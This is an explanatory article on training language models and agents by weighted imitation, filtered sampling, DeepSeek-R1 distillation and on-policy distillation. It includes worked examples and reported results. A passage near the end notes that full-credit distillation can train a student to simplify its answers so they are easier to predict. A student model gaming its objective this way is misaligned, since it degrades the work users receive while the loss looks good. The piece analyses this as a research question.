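The right-hand side shows how much the action raised or lowered the chance of that outcome. In the gambling game, gambling doubles the chance of ending with 10, but also of ending with −5. A request for 10 uses only the first fact. *RELACE* applies the comparison to both failed and successful episodes, and never shows the model the outcome while it is choosing an action. But its estimates depend on how well the model can infer from an outcome what probably led to it.

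*Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) uses the outcome as the training target instead of as an input. The language model writes an answer, a checker marks it right or wrong, and the model is trained to predict that mark with a score computed from its own probabilities. The loss also includes wrong answers, so an approach that succeeds one time in ten gets a low score instead of being treated as an example of success to copy.

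## Weighting past actions by how well they turned out

Return-conditioned policies learn to copy every recorded action and rely on a requested return to select the good ones. Another family of methods also copies recorded actions, but gives an action more weight in the loss if things went well afterwards, so it needs no requested return.

Suppose a player has a seed. Eating it gives 4 points now, while planting it gives nothing now and 6 points at harvest. If the recorded players ate and planted equally often, their average return is 5, so planting has an advantage of +1 and eating −1.

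### From a penalty to a weight

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, start from the policy-improvement formula, under which a new policy gains by choosing actions with positive advantages. The formula averages over the states that the new policy visits, but the recordings contain the states of the policy that produced them, the data policy μ. The two sets of states are similar only if the two policies are. The method therefore maximizes the expected advantage in recorded states, minus a penalty for leaving the data policy:

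Σ π(a | s) A(s, a) − t KL(π ‖ μ)

Here π is the new policy and t, the temperature, sets the size of the penalty. To find the best π, define

p(a | s) = μ(a | s) exp(A(s, a) / t) / Z(s)

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives A = t log(p / μ) + t log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

t log Z(s) − t KL(π ‖ p)

Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals p. The target is therefore the data policy multiplied by the exponential of the advantage divided by the temperature.

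The next step is to train a network to match p. Minimizing the forward KL divergence from p to the network means minimizing the cross-entropy −Σ p(a | s) log π(a | s). Since the recorded actions already come from μ, this becomes an average over the recordings of

−exp(A(s, a) / t) log π(a | s)

This is the behaviour cloning loss with a weight in front. Leaving Z(s) out of the formula changes how much each state counts but not the target within a state. If the network can't represent p, the fitted policy may differ from the best policy under the original objective, because that objective contains the reverse divergence.

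### Working through the seed game

At temperature 1, planting has a weight of 2.72 and eating 0.37, so the target probability of planting is 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37) = 0.88. Training with these weights on 500 recordings of each action gives the same result as plain cloning from 1,000 recordings in which 881 players planted.

More training on the same recordings would leave the policy's chance of planting at 88%. If the new policy collects fresh data by playing, its average return is 5.76, and the advantages become +0.24 and −1.76. They still differ by 2, so the odds of planting grow by another factor of e², or about 7.4.

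| Rounds completed | Chance of planting | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 5.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 5.96 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 6.00 |

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, prove the general rule for language models that receive one reward per answer. K exact rounds at temperature t produce the same policy as one round at temperature t / K.

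Only the weight accounts for later rewards. With a discount factor of zero, eating would have an advantage of +2 and planting −2, and the same loss on the same recordings would produce a player that eats the seed 98% of the time. *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data* (Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta, 2020) describes many reinforcement learning algorithms as alternating between finding good data and cloning it. In that analysis, the cloning step is supervised learning, up to a constant.

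### Where the weights came from

An early method in this family, from Peters and Schaal's *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* (2007), weighted each motor command of a simulated robot arm by its immediate reward alone. It built on a framework that Dayan and Hinton published in 1997. Immediate reward was enough for this task, in which the arm had to follow a given path and the reward favoured commands close to a default. After about two hours of practice, an arm with three joints produced almost the same commands as the known optimal solution.

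*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (2018) weighted actions using a critic, a learned network that estimates each action's value and can include rewards that arrive many steps later. Advantage-weighted regression simplified this by using a critic that predicts only the value of each state. An action's weight then depends on how far the observed return exceeds that prediction.

Subtracting the state's value keeps states with high returns from dominating training. In a second field, eating the seed might give 14 points and planting it 16. If the weights were exponentials of the raw returns at temperature 1, each action in this field would count about 22,000 times as much as the same action in the first. A network with limited capacity would then learn almost entirely from the second field. Using advantages instead of raw returns gives the two fields the same weights.

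Peng and colleagues compared their method with reward-weighted regression, using full returns, and with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method that trains the policy directly against a critic. These are average final returns on simulated bodies learning to move:

| Task | Reward-weighted | Advantage-weighted | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 181 | 5,067 | 5,909 |
| Half-cheetah | 1,400 | 9,136 | 9,297 |
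| Hopper | 605 | 3,405 | 2,769 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 4,996 | 8,048 |
| Walker | 406 | 5,813 | 5,805 |

The new method also reused data from earlier policies, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of subtracting the value. Removing either the subtraction or the old data on its own noticeably reduced performance. SAC generally needed less interaction with the environment to reach a given return.

*AWAC* (2020) combined a learned critic with weighted cloning so that a robot could start from recordings and keep improving through practice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) removed the need to estimate the value of any action outside the recordings. Its method, IQL, estimates the value of a state with a lopsided squared error. At a setting of 0.7, the squared error is multiplied by 0.7 when the estimate is below a recorded action's value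 and by 0.3 when it is above. In the seed game, this gives a value of 5.4 instead of the average of 5. As the setting approaches 1, the estimate approaches 6, the value of the best recorded choice. IQL then uses these state values to update the values of earlier actions.

This lets IQL join parts of different episodes. In the park from the previous section, weights based on each episode's own return would treat all the north-gate visitors' actions alike, but IQL gives a positive advantage to walking to the fountain. Roboticists still use the method. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026), for example, combines IQL with advantage-weighted cloning to learn from recordings of imperfect controllers.

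### Keeping only the successes

The simplest weights are 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Language model developers often sample many answers from a model, keep those that a checker accepts, and train on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This is usually called rejection sampling. STaR (2022) repeats this process, training on written reasoning that led to correct answers, and ReST (2023) keeps answers whose score passes a threshold.

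If the samples come from the current model, a training step on the successes is also a step of reinforcement learning. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that it has the same direction as a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The REINFORCE step equals the filtered step multiplied by the share of samples that succeeded. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the two directions can differ if filtered training gives every problem equal weight. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, REINFORCE multiplies their contributions by 0.9 and 0.1, while filtered training weights them equally.

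What happens when the recordings stay fixed? Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, prove that cloning the successes maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The student's success rate equals the average over the recordings of R × (π / μ), where π / μ compares how likely the student and the data policy are to produce that episode. Any positive number x is at least 1 + log x, so

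student's success rate ≥ data policy's success rate + average of R log(π / μ)

On the right-hand side, only the average of R log π depends on the student. This average is the cloning objective with the failures removed.

In one example, players choose between two levers. The right one always wins, the left one wins half the time, and the recorded players chose each equally often. Two-thirds of the recorded wins came from the right lever, so a student that copies only the winning choices pulls it two-thirds of the time.

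| Student's chance of pulling right | True success rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | −∞ |

The bound is exact when the student equals the data policy and gets looser as the student moves away from it. The bound is highest when the student pulls the right lever two-thirds of the time, although always pulling right would be best. Filtering keeps the left lever's wins but removes the losses that would show it is unreliable.

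Qin and Springenberg's remedy is to multiply each success by the probability that a recent copy of the student gives it, divided by the probability that the data policy gives it. In effect, the old recordings stand in for fresh ones from the improved student. With full updates, the chance of pulling right rises from two-thirds to four-fifths to eight-ninths, and on toward 1. For long texts, the ratio is a product over thousands of tokens and can become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg limit it.

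They tested this on a 32-billion-parameter model with 1,000 curated examples of mathematical reasoning. Ordinary training on those examples gave 56.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, and the reweighted version gave 66.7%, a difference of three problems. The researchers didn't have the probabilities of the model that wrote the examples, so they used those of the model they were training. In a later comparison, *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports better final performance from its own method.

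### Filtering compared with finer weights

Filtering can work as well as a learned critic when the recordings are already good. Qin and Springenberg list published scores on simulated walking tasks, where 100 is roughly expert level. On recordings of mixed quality, cloning the best tenth of episodes averaged 59.7 and IQL averaged 70.9. On expert recordings, cloning the best tenth averaged 104.3 and IQL 95.9.

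For language models, *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtering tends to do worse than standard reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning. One reason, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), is that training without negative examples encourages the model to stay close to the data, which limits its progress until it generates new samples.

Shu and colleagues compared several ways of weighting answers that a model had sampled once, before training. One weighted each answer by its raw reward, which is the same as filtering out failed answers when the reward is 0 or 1. Another used exponential weights, which still give failed answers some weight. If half the sampled answers are correct, the training target is 100% correct answers with filtering and 73% with exponential weights at temperature 1.

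| Training of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics | Accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | — |
| Raw-reward weights | 58.4% | 14.3 |
| Exponential weights | 62.0% | 13.8 |
| GRPO (reinforcement learning with fresh samples) | 61.4% | 55.7 |

These are single runs, so the small lead over GRPO means little. Still, one round of weighted imitation gained about as much here as online reinforcement learning did, in a quarter of the time.

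### When the weights are wrong

If a critic overrates an action, the imitation step copies the mistake. Suppose a critic in the seed game estimates that eating is worth 7 points instead of 4, and correctly estimates that planting is worth 6. The estimated advantages are then +0.5 for eating and −0.5 for planting. The student learns to eat the seed 73% of the time, and its average return falls from 5 to 4.54. Its loss can still be at the minimum, because the loss measures only how well the student fits the weighted data.

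The exponential magnifies such errors. Overrating an action by d multiplies its weight by exp(d / t), where t is the temperature. An error of 3 points multiplies the weight by about 20 at temperature 1 and by about 400 at temperature 0.5. A low temperature therefore makes better use of an accurate critic, but it does more damage when the critic is wrong.

Luck can cause the same problem even if the critic is exact. In the gambling game from the previous section, suppose each recording's weight is the exponential of its own result minus the average of 0.25. Each of the rare gambles that won 10 points has a weight of exp(9.75), or about 17,000, while a safe choice, worth 4 points, has a weight of 43. The few wins outweigh all the other recordings, and the student gambles 98% of the time. If the critic instead averages the results of all the gambles before the exponential is applied, the student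 gambles only about once in 1,800 games.

Peng and colleagues reduce this noise by mixing observed rewards with the critic's predictions. They also cap the weights, mainly because very large ones can make training unstable. The cap limits the effect of any single extreme estimate, but it also changes the target.

Many methods that learn values look for the action with the highest estimated value, including actions nobody tried. The data can't check the estimates for untried actions, so the search tends to find whichever action the critic overrates most. IQL avoids this by considering only recorded actions, though it can still misjudge those. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) describes a common precaution, which is to train two critics and use the lower estimate. This doesn't help if both critics overrate the same action.

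*Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high setting for IQL's lopsided error cut its total return by 16.2%. This is probably because a high setting follows the largest estimates, some of which are large by mistake.

A checker that accepts a wrong answer has the same effect as a critic that overrates an action, because the wrong answer enters the training data at full weight. Filtering also removes only what the checker tests for, so accepted answers can still have unwanted traits.

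### One round and many

If the advantages and the fit are exact, one round never lowers the return. The data policy's average advantage is zero in every state, and the weights shift probability toward actions with higher advantages, so the new policy's average advantage can't be negative. By the policy-improvement formula, the return therefore can't fall. In the seed game, the average advantage rises from 0 to 0.76.

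One round on fixed data also can't favour an action that the data never contained. The target is the data policy multiplied by a weight, so an action with zero probability in the data has zero probability in the target. If a player could sell the seed for 20 points but no recorded player did, no temperature would make selling part of the target. A neural network might still give selling some probability by generalizing from other states, but no term in the loss favours selling.

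Rare actions can be missing from the samples by chance. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, eight samples will include no correct answer in 92% of cases. Shu and colleagues point out that more passes over those samples can't add one.

Repeated rounds on new data remove this limit, so the original data no longer caps the student's ability, as with repeated copying of search. A correct answer that has a reward of 1 and starts at 1% rises to 2.7% after one exact round at temperature 1, then to 7%, 17%, 36% and 60%. Each round makes the next batch more likely to include it. A player that varies its choices may also sell the seed, even though nobody in the original recordings did, and the next round will then give selling a large weight. Only an action whose probability stays at exactly zero remains out of reach.

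Current systems combine the two kinds of training. *CUA-Master* (2026) trains computer-using agents in several rounds of imitation on recordings that passed a check. Every round restarts from the same base model and adds the newest recordings to the earlier ones. Restarting is meant to keep training from drifting, but it doesn't restore the original limit if improved agents made the newer recordings. *CUA-Master* then switches to reinforcement learning in live computer environments to get past a plateau, with rewards based on whether the agent completes the task.

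## Reasoning traces: from DeepSeek-R1 to smaller models

Once reinforcement learning has produced a good policy, supervised learning can copy that policy into another network. This is a kind of distillation, or training a student model to match a teacher model's outputs. Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues did this with networks that play Atari games in *Policy Distillation* (2015). Their teachers were deep Q-networks, trained by reinforcement learning to predict the discounted return of each action. The teachers played, and the students learned from the recorded screens and action values.

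The choice of one-step loss made a large difference. Suppose two actions have values of 5.00 and 5.02. A student that estimates 5.01 for both has a tiny squared error but doesn't rank the better action higher. Rusu and colleagues instead turned the values into probabilities at a temperature of 0.01, which gives the better action a probability of 88%, and minimized the forward KL divergence. On Breakout, this student reached 95% of its teacher's score, compared with 34% for a student trained with squared error and 78% for one that learned only the teacher's best action.

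Across ten games, students with one-fifteenth as many parameters as their teachers played about as well. Small networks trained from scratch with reinforcement learning do considerably worse. Rusu and colleagues suggest that a network needs the extra capacity to find a good policy, because it has to represent many worse ones along the way, and that storing the final policy takes much less.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

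The Chinese company DeepSeek applied the same idea to language models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a 671-billion-parameter model that had learned to predict the next token, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. A program compared the final results with a known solution or ran the code on test cases, and rewarded the correct answers. The reasoning and the answer also had to appear in the right format, though this was a smaller requirement.

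An answer's advantage was its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. All the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so a correct result at token 5,000 can make rechecking a calculation at token 500 more likely.

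During this training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches when one failed. DeepSeek gave it no examples of this behaviour for the reinforcement learning, although the web pages and books in its earlier training contained a lot of mathematical reasoning.

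The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-argument. To produce the final R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised training on cleaner text with more reinforcement learning.

### The students

The students' training data came from the same process. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each problem from an intermediate version of R1, kept only the correct ones, and removed those that were hard to read. This gave about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion in total.

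DeepSeek then trained six existing Qwen and Llama models on this text using the next-token loss, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming-contest problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
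| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, direct reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
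| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

DeepSeek ran the comparison in the second-to-last row to see whether the teacher was necessary. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The distilled model of the same size scored higher on every test, with a lead of 25.6 points on the AIME.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already writes some of the time. When DeepSeek first tried it on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A student that copies R1 gets examples of strategies it would rarely have produced itself. However, the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, and DeepSeek expects progress beyond the best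 existing models to still require large-scale reinforcement learning.

Later comparisons disagree about whether distillation or reinforcement learning is better for small models. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) favours distillation, which it tested using R1's answers to just 920 old AIME problems. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the two methods on the same questions, using models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. Only one, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, improved more with distillation. Each student in that study saw one teacher answer per question, once, far less than DeepSeek's students had. The result may therefore be due more to the small amount of teacher text than to distillation in general.

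### A path that next-token training fails to find

Reasoning traces work well as training data partly because of the order in which they present information. A simple puzzle shows why the order matters. Suppose a graph has two paths that start at node 5:

- 5 → 12 → 8 → 30
- 5 → 41 → 17 → 26

A model receives the connections in random order, along with the start node, 5, and the goal node, 26. It has to write the path 5, 41, 17, 26. The node numbers change in every example, so the model can't memorize the answer.

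Bachmann and Nagarajan found in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that next-token training fails on this task, which they call the path-star graph. During training, the model predicts each node given the correct earlier nodes. To predict 17 after 41, it only has to find the connection that starts at 41. It soon learns this rule, and the loss on the later nodes falls almost to zero without the model ever using the goal.

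Only the choice between 12 and 41 still requires looking ahead. The model could work backwards from 26 to 17 and from 17 to 41, but training on the later nodes no longer teaches it these steps, because it can already predict those nodes without them. The loss on the first choice doesn't help much either, because a method that gets one backward step wrong ends up at an arbitrary node and does no better than guessing. If there are ten possible operations for each step and the path needs five steps, only one combination in 100,000 works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn the first choice alone grows exponentially with the number of steps.

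The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 graphs until the models got every training example right. On new graphs, the models solved about half the puzzles with two paths and a fifth of those with five, the same as guessing. When the researchers gave the models a wrong first node, they almost always followed that path to its end.

The average over tokens hides this failure. In the example, a model that guesses the first choice and then follows the connections predicts 83% of the nodes correctly when given the correct earlier ones, but it finds only half the paths. Unlike the kart, which drifts off the track after a series of small errors, this model goes wrong at the first step because it never learns the one decision that matters.

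### Writing the steps first

Bachmann and Nagarajan then reversed the answer, so the model had to write 26, 17, 41, 5. The model could now find each node from the one before it with a single lookup, and even models with no previous training learned the task. The reversed answer contains the same nodes, but the model no longer has to do several steps of work before writing the first one.

A model can also write the backward path as notes and then give the answer in the usual order. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) trained language models to do this in *The Depth Ceiling*. After 20 training updates, the models had learned to solve graphs that require looking 20 steps ahead.

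Xu and colleagues also tested how far models could look ahead without notes. A small transformer trained to predict only the first choice learned to look three steps ahead, so the failure on this task is not quite complete. GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached five steps after fine-tuning. Training on six-step graphs produced only guesses, but models trained on shorter graphs could sometimes handle up to eight. The models could thus carry out longer searches than they could discover from the final answer alone. This fits Blondel and colleagues' point that the best next-token predictor looks ahead, but ordinary training may not find it.

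Other researchers have changed the training text or the loss:

- Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Looking beyond the next token*, copied a later part of the path into the text before the first choice. With two paths of length ten, ordinary training reached 50%. A model that learned to write such a subgoal before its answer reached 91%, with essentially the same next-token loss.
- Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained models to predict the next two tokens at once. On graphs with two five-node paths, accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Predicting the second token teaches the network to look at the goal, and it can then find the node that leads there.
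- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that predicting four tokens at once still failed with five paths of length five. Learning which tokens would come sooner solved the task.
- *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports nearly perfect accuracy from standard diffusion language models, which can fill in an answer in any order, on a task where a left-to-right model only guessed.
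- Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, let a model compute several steps ahead internally before it chose a token. It solved 35.5% of 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.5% for ordinary training.

Thankaraj and colleagues' method is the closest to distilling reasoning traces, because the information about later steps is in the text itself.

### What a reasoning trace adds

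A trace helps with a mathematics problem in the same way that the backward path helps with the graph. If a student had to give the answer immediately, one token would depend on the whole calculation. When the calculation comes first, each line depends mainly on the lines before it, and the student gets feedback on every line.

DeepSeek points out that human solutions tend to omit the checking and reconsideration that a model could learn from. In one of its published training examples, the problem is to find the value of n that makes a certain minimum a whole number. The model derives a short formula, writes that it looks too simple, and rechecks its steps before continuing. A student that learns to predict this text learns to check a result at that point, although it gets no reward for checking.

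R1's traces also include some mistakes and how R1 corrected them. Polished solutions rarely show this, just as the expert in the kart game rarely drives near the edge. A smaller student may still make mistakes that don't appear in R1's traces.

### How much a thousand examples can teach

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 examples. They started with 59,029 questions and collected reasoning traces from a Gemini model. They removed questions that smaller or similar Qwen models could answer, then chose examples from 50 subject areas, favoring long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the model's AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

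Making the model think for longer raised the score to 56.7%, a further gain of only two problems. Whenever the model tried to stop too early, the researchers' software removed the stop marker and added the word "Wait".

*LIMO* (2025) reports 57.1% on the AIME after training on 817 examples. It suggests that a model may already have the knowledge it needs from pretraining and need only a few good demonstrations of how to use it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the 1,000-example result in the same way.

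In *s1*, the quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial improvement over the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 picked at random did much worse. More data can still help if it is good, as DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 72.6% after training on 800 times as many examples.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the *s1* data to be correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. The 920 R1 answers in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* were also unfiltered, and about 15% of them were wrong. Rewards had already shaped R1's strategies during its training, so even a trace with a wrong answer could demonstrate a useful strategy.

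### What does not carry over

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues gave an earlier warning in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers, and human raters often judged the smaller models' answers to be about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the smaller models had learned ChatGPT's confident style but had closed little of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the training data covered well. The researchers concluded that a better base model would help more than additional imitation.

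The later results are compatible with this. R1's students started from stronger models, and their examples contained the working as well as the answer. Most of the examples were mathematics and programming problems, and most of the tests measured those same skills. The smallest student beat GPT-4o by about 20 points on the AIME, but scored 16 points lower on both the science questions and the programming problems. A small network seems to learn a method for checking algebra more easily than broad scientific knowledge.

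Long tasks with tools are harder to learn by copying. DeepSeek's examples were mostly single exchanges, which it says may limit R1's ability in longer conversations. A browser agent also faces the same problem as the kart, because one wrong click can lead to a screen that never appears in the teacher's recordings. The agents in *CUA-Master*, for instance, needed reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

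### Disputes over copying

A student can learn from a model's text without access to the model's weights or permission from its owner. In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had inappropriately distilled its models. *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it did not intentionally add OpenAI's outputs in the last phase of pretraining. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Deliberate and accidental copying are hard to tell apart from a finished model, since a student can also pick up another model's answers from the open web.

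### What the loss guarantees

R1's students learned strategies that R1 had learned through rewards, but they received no rewards for correct answers in their own training. A student that matched R1's probabilities exactly would get the same share of answers right on the same kinds of problems.

Real students don't match their teachers exactly, and the average loss may not reflect how much the difference matters. Suppose the answer depends on one token in a 5,000-token trace, and the student gives that token half the probability that the teacher does. This adds 0.69 to the loss on that token but only 0.00014 to the average, yet the student may fail at least twice as often. A harmless difference in wording could add just as much to the loss.

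A student also lowers its loss by copying R1's unhelpful habits. For example, DeepSeek reports that R1 sometimes reasons at great length about simple questions. If the training examples contain such reasoning, the student learns to copy it, even when a short answer would be just as accurate. DeepSeek says reinforcement learning could substantially improve the students, because it would reward their own successful answers.

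## A teacher that grades the student's own tokens

R1's students trained on text R1 wrote, so their training rarely covered their own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, which adapts DAgger to language models, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, describes a simple version:

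1. Give the student a prompt and let it write an answer.
2. Run the teacher over the answer once. This gives the probability p(a | s) that the teacher would have chosen each token a after the text s that precedes it.
3. Compare it with the student's own probability, q(a | s). The token's reward is log [p(a | s) / q(a | s)].
4. Make tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely, then repeat with new answers.

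If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is +0.47. Averaged over the student's possible next tokens, the reward is the negative reverse KL divergence.

The teacher grades every token, whereas reinforcement learning on answers gives one grade for thousands of tokens. In one example, a small student model was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher gave its lowest grades to the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

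### The savings

Thinking Machines Lab built on results from Alibaba's Qwen3 team, who had compared two ways to continue after ordinary distillation:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation from teacher-written text | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

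In its own replication, Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 400,000 teacher-written examples, which brought it to 60% on the AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. By extrapolation, reaching 70% with teacher-written examples alone would have taken about two million examples and 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether one counts the computation used to write them. Neither comparison includes the computation used to train the teacher.

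The initial training on teacher-written text matters because on-policy distillation, like reinforcement learning, can reward only what the student already writes some of the time.

### The term that a discount factor of zero drops

Thinking Machines Lab sets the discount factor to zero, so a token's update depends only on that token's reward. The company calls a positive discount factor more mathematically correct but found it did not improve performance.

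By the KL identity for optimal planners, the divergence over a whole answer equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token, over text that the student writes. A change to the student affects this sum by changing how well the student matches the teacher after a given piece of text, and by changing which text the student writes.

Let rₜ be the reward of token t, and let ∇ log q(aₜ | sₜ) be the change in the network's weights that makes this token more likely. The direction that reduces the whole divergence fastest is

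expected sum over t of (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) ∇ log q(aₜ | sₜ)

Rewards from before token t don't appear. They are already fixed when the student chooses the token, and ∇ log q averages to zero over the possible choices, because their probabilities always add up to 1. With a discount factor γ, the bracket becomes rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ and so on. Setting γ to zero leaves only rₜ and drops

expected sum over t of (rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T) ∇ log q(aₜ | sₜ)

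This term favours tokens that lead to text where the student will agree with the teacher. *GR-OPD* (2026) traces the split to MiniLLM, an earlier distillation method.

The two versions have different best solutions only when the student can't match the teacher everywhere.

### Steering toward what is easy to match

Suppose a teacher starts its answers with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. The student can match the teacher exactly after A, but its best attempt after B still leaves a divergence of 1.

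With a discount factor of zero, the student learns to open with A 60% of the time. At that point both openings have a reward of zero, so training stops changing their probabilities. The student runs into the unavoidable divergence in 40% of its answers, for an average divergence of 0.4.

With full credit for later tokens, opening with B also costs the 1 that follows. Training therefore moves the student toward A until the two openings have equal returns:

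log (0.6 / q) = log (0.4 / (1 − q)) − 1

Here q is the student's probability of opening with A, and the solution is q = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4e⁻¹) ≈ 0.80. The student's total divergence falls from 0.4 to 0.29, so it matches the teacher better over whole answers by copying the opening less accurately.

The effect grows quickly with the size of the later mismatch:

| Divergence after B | Opens with A, discount factor 0 | Opens with A, full credit |
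|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.6% |

A language model can easily reach a divergence of 5, because a mismatch of 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. If B begins a long, careful proof and A begins a short, routine answer, full credit trains the student to stop attempting proofs. This is a version of the worry that an imitator would simplify its answers to make them easier to predict. The one-step loss removes the incentive to simplify.

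The one-step loss still trains the student to account for later tokens, because the teacher's probabilities reflect where each opening tends to lead. *OPPO* (2026) makes this connection explicit by using the log ratio at a single token in place of the token's long-run advantage, assuming the teacher is close to optimal.

The drawback is that a student with a discount factor of zero keeps starting proofs it can't finish, much like the student that waited and then had to guess between two buttons.

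### Why developers leave the term out

The term is usually left out because it makes the update noisier. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove worst-case bounds on how much the estimated update varies from one batch of answers to the next. For answers of T tokens, the bound on the variance grows with T² if each token is credited only with its own reward, and with T⁴ if each token is credited with rewards from the whole answer. Doubling the length multiplies the first bound by 4 and the second by 16.

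In a small experiment, one teacher moved a point left along a line to a target, another moved it right, and a single small student network learned from both. With a discount factor of zero, the student headed for the correct target in every run. With full credit, it often drifted off and settled in the wrong region.

*β-OPSD* (2026) reports results less favourable to the one-step version in self-distillation, where a model learns from a version of itself. Adding credit from later tokens raised accuracy from 32.8% to 38.3% on the 2025 AIME and from 13.1% to 16.7% on HMMT, another competition, but only from 49.4% to 50.6% on the 2024 AIME. A teacher so close to the student may produce less noisy rewards, which would make the credit from later tokens more usable.

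*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimated the dropped term directly and tested whether it opposed the one-step update strongly enough to cancel the update's progress. It did so at 1 of 20 checkpoints in a programming run, and at 8 of 20 and 7 of 20 in two mathematics runs. At those checkpoints, the student was getting closer to the teacher on its current text while moving toward text where the two disagreed more. The estimates are noisy, but they suggest that the dropped term is not always small.

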